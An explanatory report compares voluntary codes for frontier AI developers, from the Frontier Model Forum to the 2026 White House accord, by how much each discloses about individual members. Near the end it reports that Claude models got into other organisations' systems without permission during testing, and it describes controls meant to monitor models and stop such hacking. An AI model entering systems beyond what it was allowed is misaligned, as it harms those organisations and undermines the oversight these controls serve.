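# Industry codes for frontier AI developers and whether they disclose how members perform

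## What industry codes are and what they can reveal about a member

An industry code is a written set of promises about conduct that several companies make together, with no legal duty to keep them. Companies that build advanced AI have signed several since 2023, and most of the promises concern testing, security, outside audits and public reporting. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December under one such code, a White House accord that carries no penalties.

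By January, the public may learn which of the six companies say they have hired auditors, but the terms guarantee very little else. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies need not publish what the auditors find, according to *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* (PYMNTS). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Infosecurity Magazine) adds that the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board. An auditor could therefore find serious faults at one company and none at another without the public being able to tell the difference.

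Chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have had similar arrangements for decades, and how much outsiders can learn from them about a named firm varies widely.

### Companies, codes and the bodies that run them

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. These companies often have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what safeguards they trigger. A company might commit, for instance, to tighter security once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Each company can rewrite its own framework alone, whereas an industry code is shared between companies, although some codes require little more than that each company have a framework.

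An industry body is an organisation funded and governed by its member companies, such as a trade association. The best known in AI is the Frontier Model Forum. A company that has signed a code is a signatory, whether or not an industry body runs the code. The pledges that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 had signatories but no industry body running them. Without such a body, nobody has the ongoing job of collecting reports or following up with companies that don't send them.

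Self-certification is a company's own statement that it meets a code, accepted without an outside check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined the 2023 pledges and the later Seoul summit pledges, and found that self-reporting was the only way the companies were held to account. The companies had also designed the commitments and chosen the criteria for judging them.

A self-regulatory organisation, which is funded by its industry, goes much further. It writes rules for its members, examines those members and can punish them, often under a government regulator. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers and investment firms. FINRA can draft its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, must approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch stresses in Le360's *OpenAI,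 Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026).

"Industry self-regulation" is a looser term that also covers arrangements unlike FINRA. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses it for arrangements in which the participating companies set the standards and rely on reputation, contracts and peer pressure to enforce them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a body that grew out of a proposal for an AI version of FINRA, according to The Straits Times in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. However, they intend to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It could then resemble FINRA in its funding and examinations but lack the legal backing that FINRA's rules have. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not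 Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight.

Some codes have a legal backstop, which is a law or regulator that can act when a company breaks a voluntary promise or falsely claims to have kept it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has one because it is meant to turn duties in the EU's AI Act into concrete steps.

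### The working parts of a code

Suppose five companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Damson and Elm, sign a code whose only promise is to test every model before release. In the first year they release twenty models between them. Alder tests all four of its models before release, Birch tests both of its models, and Elm tests all three. Cedar tests four out of five, and Damson tests three out of six. An outsider who wants to learn Damson's testing record depends on six parts of the code, which operate in order, and the information can be lost at any of them.

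The first feature of a code is **entry**, the terms on which a company may join. If the five companies only had to sign, the list of members contains no information about their testing, since Damson got in as easily as Alder. If the code had required a year of test records from applicants, membership would provide some information. A list of signatories can also become outdated, because a company can stop regarding itself as bound without announcing it or removing its name. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after the 2024 US election, a reporter asked 16 signatories of the 2023 White House pledges whether they still meant to keep them. Only some explicitly said they did, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

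**The written promise** can be too vague to show whether a member kept it. "Test every model before release" leaves open whether an update to an old model counts as a model, whether a trial with ten thousand customers counts as release, and how thorough a test has to be. Damson could settle all of this in its own favour and announce a perfect year. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, makes a similar complaint about the White House accord in Homeland Security News Wire. The signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt certain controls, and nothing a company does could prove that statement false. The complaint is slightly too strong, because the accord also has a line saying that the companies "are committed to doing this", which The Western Journal quotes in *White House Releases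 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the commitment is to "robust" controls, and two people could look at the same controls and disagree about whether they are robust.

Vague wording, broad discretion and unpublished standards can all limit what a code reveals about a member. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU code leaves companies considerable discretion in how they comply, so two signatories may both meet their commitments while doing quite different things. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. Participating companies know the details, but anyone else could have a model's complete test results and still not know whether it had passed.

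After making the promise, a member issues **a report** on what it did, either to whoever runs the code or directly to the public. The member normally decides what to count. Cedar might leave out the small model it never got round to testing, arguing that the code is not about small models, and it might sincerely believe this.

**The check** is a comparison of that report with the facts by somebody other than the member. Under self-certification nobody makes this comparison, so Cedar's figure is accepted as reported. *Beyond Training* argues that an attestation (a formal statement that a system or process is as described) needs a trusted third party to be meaningful, and that companies regulating only themselves have no such party. The paper accepts that a consortium could set up accredited laboratories or bring in independent auditors, but treats that as a different arrangement. Even then,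 much depends on what the checker is asked to confirm. If Damson hires an auditor only to confirm that it has a testing procedure, the audit will establish only that the procedure exists.

Information can still be lost at **publication**, even if every earlier part has worked. The code's administrators may hold an accurate, audited count for each of the five companies but release only an average, or nothing. They may do this to protect Damson or the five companies' shared reputation.

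The last element is **the consequence**, which is whatever happens to a member that has fallen short. It might be a deadline for fixing the problem, a fine, expulsion or a referral to a regulator. A public consequence is also a disclosure, and often the easiest one to understand, since people who would never open a table of test counts will understand that a company has been expelled. The public learns nothing from a private warning. If a member such as Damson resigns and the body gives no reason, the public can see only that its name is missing from next year's list.

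Later parts of a code can't recover information lost in earlier ones. If a commitment is too vague to break, an honest auditor will find that every company has kept it, and publishing the findings in detail won't show how the companies perform.

### Five levels of disclosure

Codes can be ranked by how much they reveal about each company. The table applies this ranking to the invented group.

| Disclosure level | What the code publishes | What readers would see | What they could tell about Damson |
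|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names of signatories only | Five companies have promised to test every model before release | It signed |
| 1 | Combined results for the whole group | Members tested 16 of 20 models (80%) before release | It may have missed some, or none |
| 2 | Each member's own account in its own format | Alder lists four models with test dates; Birch calls testing central to its culture; Cedar covers its "major" models; Damson describes its 40-person testing team; Elm says it tested everything | It has a testing team |
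| 3 | Results for each named member on common measures | Alder 4 of 4, Birch 2 of 2, Cedar 4 of 5, Damson 3 of 6, Elm 3 of 3 | It released half of its models untested |
| 4 | Named shortfalls and what followed | The four untested models by name; Cedar tested its one within a month; Damson had 90 days to test its three, tested two and withdrew the third | Which promises it broke, and what happened next |

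The combined figure at level 1 can hide large differences between members. Readers would see the same 80% if Damson had tested all its models and Cedar had tested only one in five. A combined figure of 100% would show that every member had tested all its models, so a group average hides individual companies' results only when some of them have fallen short.

Level 2 produces far more text than level 1, but a reader may learn less from it. Birch tested both of its models and Damson tested only three of its six, yet both companies wrote about their commitment to testing in ways that don't reveal this difference. Alder gave a full list. A suspicious reader might infer that the companies without lists have something to hide, which is true of Damson but not of Birch.

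Level 3 is the first level at which all members count the same things over the same period. This requires promises precise enough to count, so disclosure depends on how the code is drafted. The scale measures how much a code reveals, not whether the information is true. A level 3 table could still be self-certified, with five companies filling in their own figures and nobody checking them.

Level 4 adds the consequence. If there was none, the entry should say so. A code can reach level 4 for the few cases somebody investigated while revealing nothing about the rest. If such a code publishes a ruling against Damson and none against Elm, readers can't tell whether Elm kept its promise or nobody investigated it.

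The terms of the White House accord guarantee only level 0. A company that chose to publish something about its auditor would raise its own disclosure to level 2, but the other five could publish something different or nothing.

### Policies, activities and results

The levels don't specify what kind of fact a company discloses, and three kinds are easy to confuse. Elm, which has a perfect score on the invented code, could disclose a policy, such as a rule that staff must test every model before release. It could disclose an activity, such as the fact that staff tested three models this year. Or it could disclose a result, such as the fact that tests showed one of the three could break into a company's computer network and Elm still released it unchanged.

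All three statements could be true together, and Elm would have kept its promise, because the promise was to test. Nobody had promised to act on what the tests found. A level 3 table of such a promise would put Elm level with Alder and well ahead of Cedar, although Cedar's one untested model might be harmless. ("Results" in the definition of the levels means scores against whatever the code promises, and a code that promises only activities will yield only scores for activity.)

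Policies and activities are still worth disclosing. A company without a testing policy probably tests less, and somebody can at least verify a count of tests. But neither is evidence that a model is safe or that a safeguard works. Real reports tend to mix these kinds of disclosure with results. According to FedScoop, Salesforce said in an autumn 2024 update on its 2023 pledges that it had improved its red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults, which is an activity. It also said that certain changes had reduced toxic output, which is a result, though only for one feature.

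The same categories apply to the December 2026 commitments. According to CNA (2026), by the end of the year the six companies are to announce a process for putting internal controls in place, and by the end of January they are to have minimum standards for those controls. The process and the standards are policies. Hiring an auditor is an activity, as is the board committee meeting that each company will "aim" to hold by 31 January. A result would be an auditor's finding on whether a particular company's controls work, which the timetable does not include.

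## What the AI industry's own bodies ask of members and publish about them

Outsiders can learn very little about individual companies from the AI industry's own bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, which includes most of the leading American developers, publishes its members' names but not their results (level 0). China's AI Industry Alliance has collected companies' own descriptions of their safety practices (level 2 at most). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but press accounts don't mention whether it would publish anything about its members.

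### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum is a non-profit that runs on its members' fees and does not lobby. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report*. Each of the six people on its board works for a different member company. If the board had to decide whether a member had fallen short, one of that member's own employees would decide alongside employees of five other members.

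The Frontier Model Forum requires more than a signature to join. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute to the Forum's work. To show the track record, the company must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also provide evidence that it supports safety research and reviews its models throughout their life. The review process must be one that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, so a company could meet this condition without ever having delayed a model.

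Outsiders can learn something from a company's membership, but mostly about the company at the time it joined. They can read its guidelines, while the evidence on its reviews and research goes to the Forum. Absence is harder to interpret, because the membership list doesn't show whether a company applied and failed or never applied. This is true of xAI, which in July 2026 was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

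Members have light duties after joining. They must take part in workshops and other activities and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The membership page lists no commitment to test each new model, so members have no such commitment to report on. Neither the page nor the annual report describes a procedure for reviewing members after admission, publishing the outcome or expelling a member. If the Forum's bylaws include one, the annual report does not record its use.

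The annual report is mostly about the members' joint work. It lists technical reports on subjects such as capability assessments, safeguards and third-party assessments, and it names the four founders among the backers of a $12 million fund for safety research. One grant from the fund supported a 322-question test of whether an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The report describes the test but doesn't include any member's score.

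In May 2025, the Forum also published a brief on an emerging consensus about how capable a model must be in biology before it may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. A level 3 comparison needs a shared threshold like this. But the annual report doesn't show which members' models have reached the threshold, or what the companies did in response.

### Biological test results and confidential warnings

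Companies can have good reasons not to publish some safety information. Detailed results of a biological test could show an attacker which model to use or which questions produce useful answers. In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting information from such tests into three tiers, with some released to the public, some shared only within networks of trusted experts, and the rest kept private.

According to the annual report, the proposal is meant to balance the benefits of transparency against "information and attention hazards". An information hazard is a true fact that could help someone do harm. An attention hazard is publicity that draws would-be attackers to a method they might otherwise have overlooked.

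Suppose a company finds that its model can help a novice rescue a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. It might tell the public that it ran the test and added safeguards, tell trusted experts how well the model scored, and tell nobody which prompts worked. Keeping the prompts secret would not stop anyone from publishing whether each company had run the tests it promised. The hazards are a reason to withhold parts of a result, but a much weaker reason to withhold a company's record of meeting its commitments. The Forum presented the tiers as preliminary thinking among its members, and the annual report doesn't record which members follow the proposal.

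Members also exchange warnings that the public doesn't see. They signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page defines:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.
- **Threats** include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and information about who might be behind them.
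- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum had supported their efforts to make their models safer. Such sharing could be valuable even if the public learns nothing from it. If Birch, one of the five invented companies, discovers a jailbreak that also works on Damson's model, it can warn Damson without alerting attackers.

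But the update omits the number of warnings, the names of companies with flaws and which flaws they fixed. Sharing is voluntary, so even the other members can't be sure whether a company that shares nothing has found no problems or has kept them to itself. The Forum intends to try sharing information with some developers outside its membership. It also plans to release more about the resources members have developed through the agreement, such as guidance on how models should respond to questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show how well a particular member protects its models.

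The Forum's own publications remain at level 0. Its entry rules lead to some level 2 disclosure because each member must publish guidelines for managing risk, but these guidelines are policies rather than reports of how members perform.

### China's AI Industry Alliance

The Alliance has closer ties to government than the Forum does. China's industry ministry guides this industry consortium, and a think tank within the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), serves as its secretariat. In December 2024, the Alliance released a set of safety commitments with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that earlier recommendations from the Alliance's working groups became a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation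 algorithms and deepfakes. Signatories therefore have some reason to expect these voluntary commitments could also become law.

Signatories to the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) promise to set up safety teams, test models before releasing or updating them, protect their data, secure their infrastructure, disclose their safety measures and pursue safety research. The promise to test is fairly concrete, but others leave more to the company. For example, each signatory sets its own "realistic safety risk baselines" and could choose undemanding ones. Singer contrasts this with the international commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024, which focus on defining red lines and the steps a company would take if it reached them. The Chinese text sets no entry requirements, no timetable for reporting and no penalty.

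The Alliance followed up on the promise to disclose in July 2025, when 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their safety practices, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance. The examples covered topics such as safety team structure, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. By January 2026 the commitments had 22 signatories.

Forty-three examples is a small number for 18 companies and six commitments, since one example per company for each commitment would have made 108. One example might cover several commitments, and a company that disclosed nothing about data security may still protect its data well. But CAICT calls the 43 examples "typical practices", and such a set is unlikely to include a model that a company failed to test. The examples are also policies and activities rather than results.

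CAICT's report gives only the totals, without naming the 18 companies or showing which examples came from each. It refers readers to a disclosure website, and the scheme reaches level 2 only if that website attributes each example to a company. A signatory that did not take part remains at level 0.

In January 2026, CAICT still described testing as something the industry could do in future to ensure that companies' disclosures were true. It already has some of the means to do this, since it tests models itself. In the same report, CAICT says that language models give false or unfounded answers at least 10% of the time in its tests, and that models which also handle images or other media do so at least 30% of the time. It doesn't link these figures to named models, so readers can't tell which companies' models are worst. CAICT also thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their guidance and support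 with the report, which makes it a poor substitute for an independent assessment of those companies.

Even who has signed can be hard to establish. In July 2025 CAICT led the release of an expanded set of commitments through CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, but the published text of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has no list of signatories. Readers therefore can't use it to confirm DeepSeek's absence or find out whether the company refused to sign.

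### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with a much broader role than the Forum's. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that industry should provide most of the money and the federal government should oversee the work, on the model of FINRA. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

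Hassabis does not say whether the body would publish its findings. Even if it did not, the public could infer that any frontier model on the American market had passed the tests if they became compulsory, but not while they remained voluntary. Hassabis also expects companies to value the title of "Frontier Lab". Outsiders could easily mistake it for a mark of safety, but companies would earn it by building models that meet capability benchmarks.

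The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, TechCentral reported. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power to block a model's release from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Bloomberg then reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the new body. This would have affected the body's powers, because the commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, as Fortune (2026) explains.

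The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, attributes the setback to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find agreement within the industry before the government became involved. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together, The Straits Times reported. By late September, they hoped to launch their own body, without federal oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

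Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the planned authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group was still debating whether the authority should also test models itself, alongside the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some members thought the centre had too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

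These reported functions could fix weaknesses in existing codes, such as vague promises and unchecked reports, but they don't determine whether the public would see what the auditors found. Guidelines for reporting incidents, for instance, could require either a public notice or a confidential message to the authority. The companies had not set out any enforcement powers by 28 September, according to Stan. The authority has no disclosure level yet, and the four functions are compatible with any level from 0 to 4.

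The companies hadn't settled the terms of membership either. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Until then, even a full set of published results would omit some companies that a customer or regulator might want to compare.

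Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian AI developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding what they are. His objection matters for disclosure as well as competition, because companies that choose how safety is measured can choose measures on which they do well. Even accurate published results could then mislead readers about which company is safest.

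Others doubt that an industry body is the right answer. Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. 李 recounts that one person who had been involved in the Forum's work thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public concern without solving the problem. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) opposes a regulator under White House control but wants the bodies that set standards and audit companies to be independent.

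The most detailed outside analysis dates from July, when federal oversight was still part of the plan. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare industry funding to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also note that developers currently give evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator may therefore need a company's permission to publish criticism, and could lose access to the company's next model by asking.

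The three analysts also warn that some findings would be sensitive for national security, and that the authority would become a target for spies because it would have early access to every developer's models. They recommend that money from AI companies not influence the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Companies would instead pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use.

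## Self-certification under commitments brokered by governments

Governments arranged the best-known codes for AI developers, but the codes mostly rely on companies to report on themselves. Under four of the five main schemes, each company does some public reporting in its own words (level 2). The newest, the White House accord of September 2026, adds outside auditors but doesn't guarantee any public account of how a company is performing (level 0).

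### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign, in July 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Others joined later. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

1. Test models through red-teaming by staff and outsiders.
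2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
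8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The sixth promise requires a company to publish a report for each significant new public release, covering its safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The company must also describe its red-teaming procedures, but it can hold back findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. On paper this is quite demanding, because readers would get test results as well as policies and activities.

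However, the companies don't send these reports to anyone in particular. The reports have no set template or deadline, and the commitments name no body to monitor the companies and set no penalty for publishing nothing. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations covered much the same issues.

It can also be unclear whether a company has promised a report. The promises about particular models cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every leading model since then is covered. But if the frontier moves with each release, a company has promised a report only when its model is more powerful than all others. Suppose Alder releases the most powerful model yet in March, and Cedar releases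 a slightly weaker one in April. Cedar could argue that it never promised a report on its model, even though that model might be just as dangerous. It could also argue that the release was not "significant".

Outsiders can check a few of the promises without a report from the company. A reward scheme for finding flaws has to be public to work, and the companies promised tools that would let people check whether content came from their systems. But nobody outside a company can see how well it guards its model weights, and the security promise does not require companies to report on this.

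The commitments reach level 2 for companies that publish reports and stay at level 0 for those that don't. When a company publishes nothing, readers may not be able to tell whether it broke a promise or had no model that the commitments covered.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included most of the leading American developers as well as companies from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

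The companies reaffirmed eight practices that match the 2023 promises almost item for item. The main addition, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is a promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework must cover four things:

- the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and how the company chose them
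- examples of situations that would cross a threshold
- the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds
- what the company would do if a model reached one.

In an extreme case, a company that could not reduce the risk enough would have to stop developing the model or not release it.

A single document with a due date makes it much easier to see which companies have not published than it was under the 2023 commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed six signatories without a published framework in late 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Two of the six, 01.AI and MiniMax, had signed only days before the deadline. The later commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline and assign no one to follow up with companies that miss it.

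The Seoul commitments also set no format, so it can be hard to decide whether a document counts as a safety framework. METR found that IBM summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, while Samsung published a framework about AI that runs on its devices. A strict reader might count neither, but the commitments give nobody the authority to decide.

After publishing a framework, a company must tell the public how it is carrying out the framework. It can withhold information that would increase risk, as well as sensitive commercial information if disclosure would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company decides whether these exceptions apply, and it doesn't have to announce that it has withheld anything.

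These exceptions can make a careful company look the same as a careless one. Suppose Cedar tests a model and finds it is close to the company's threshold for helping with biological weapons. Cedar keeps the result private so that attackers don't learn which model to use. Damson never runs the test, so it has no result to publish. Readers would see a framework from each company but no results, so they couldn't tell which one had run the test.

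A company that withholds details from the public should still share them, as appropriate, with "trusted actors" such as its home government. The signatories have their headquarters in six countries, so even if every company told its own government everything, no single authority would have the information to compare them all.

The exceptions don't apply to each company's related promise to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing its models, its framework and whether it follows that framework. A company could satisfy this by stating that no outsiders are involved, which would still be useful to know. Companies can change their approach over time if they publish the change and their reasons, so a reader can compare versions of a framework to find out when a company has weakened its rules.

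The Seoul commitments are at level 2. The framework is a policy, and a company has wide discretion over how much it reveals about carrying it out.

### The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework

The White House and Seoul commitments let each company choose what its report looks like, while the Hiroshima framework has a shared questionnaire. The framework grew out of a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published in October 2023. The code has eleven recommended actions, such as testing for risks, investing in security and reporting publicly on what systems can and can't do.

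In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, launched the questionnaire for companies to report on their use of the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged to complete it. Companies send their answers to the OECD, which publishes them online under each company's name. The first reports were due in April 2025, and companies can update theirs each year.

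The questions cover seven subjects:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting on advanced AI systems
- governance and incidents
- marking AI-generated content
- research on safety
- benefits to society.

Every company answers the same questions, so readers can compare the answers. This improves on the earlier schemes, where one company might write about security and another about bias.

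But the questions mostly ask how a company does something, and the company answers in free text. One asks how it tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development, for example through red-teaming. Salesforce, which also pledged to take part, could repeat its 2024 statement that it had improved its red-teaming. That answer would be relevant, but a reader would still not know how many systems Salesforce had tested, what the testers found or whether the company had delayed a release as a result.

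It would be more useful to ask Damson how many models it released during the year and how many of them it tested before release, because it could not answer by describing its testing team.

The OECD does not audit the answers. Taking part is voluntary, and a company that submits nothing has no report on the website but faces no penalty. The framework therefore stays at level 2. It has the common format that a level 3 table needs, but not the common measures.

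### The EU code of practice

Companies report far more under the European Union's code, but mostly to a regulator. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the code, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they meet those duties. A company that refuses to sign still has the duties and must show in some other way that it complies. Meta announced the same month that it would not sign.

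The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can sign some chapters without signing the others, and xAI initially signed only the one on safety and security. That chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

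For these models, a signatory sends three kinds of document to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI:

- **A safety framework**, which the company must provide within five business days of adopting it. The AI Office gets the full text without the company's usual deletions.
- **A model report**, normally due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market. It explains how the company assessed the risks, what it found, which safeguards it used and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also pass on any reports from outside evaluators.
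- **Incident reports**, which are due between two and fifteen days after the company learns of a serious incident, depending on the type of harm.

The public sees much less, because a company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A published summary of a model report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to one it has already assessed.

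Suppose Birch and Cedar each release a model that gives some help to people trying to build a biological weapon. The AI Office would receive both companies' test methods, scores and reasons for going ahead. The public might read only that each company had assessed biological risk and found it acceptable with safeguards in place. The public could not tell if Cedar's model had scored much worse than Birch's.

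Under the code's transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard form about each model, including its design, its training data and the energy used to train it. They give parts of the form to businesses that build products on the model, and other parts to the AI Office when it asks. The code only encourages them to consider publishing the information.

A signatory that reports nothing risks more under this code than under any of the other schemes, because the Commission can demand documents under the AI Act and fine companies that break it. But the code doesn't commit the AI Office to publishing a comparison of signatories or a list of their shortfalls. Public disclosure under the code is therefore at level 2, though the AI Office may hold enough information to produce something close to level 3.

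### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had accepted both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

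The accord has four promises, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as layers of controls and audits. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. These should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should oversee all this and receive the reports.

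Those reports go no further than the board. The accord doesn't name a federal agency to supervise the companies, create a government certificate, or specify what an auditor must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The governance expert Luiza Jarovsky, cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, noted that it also doesn't define "alignment" or propose a way to measure it. Two companies could therefore hire auditors to do very different work.

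The part of the accord about hacking responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents, Infosecurity Magazine notes. The public learned of these cases through disclosures made outside the accord. If a similar incident happened again, the accord would call for the company to fix the problem but would not call for it to tell anyone outside the company.

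The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Connor Martin, the former negotiator who criticised the accord's wording, notes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that this is the only place where the companies state what they "will" do. These meetings could matter a great deal for disclosure, because companies need shared standards before anyone can compare their results. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that joint standard-setting may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

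The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal AI policy. The White House then published five commitments, only one of which involves an announcement. Stan lists all five with their deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What it must make public |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing |
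| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Nothing, not even the auditor's name |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Nothing |

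The roadmap will describe policy rather than results, but it could be useful later. If a company announces that it will have a particular control by June, journalists can ask in July whether it does.

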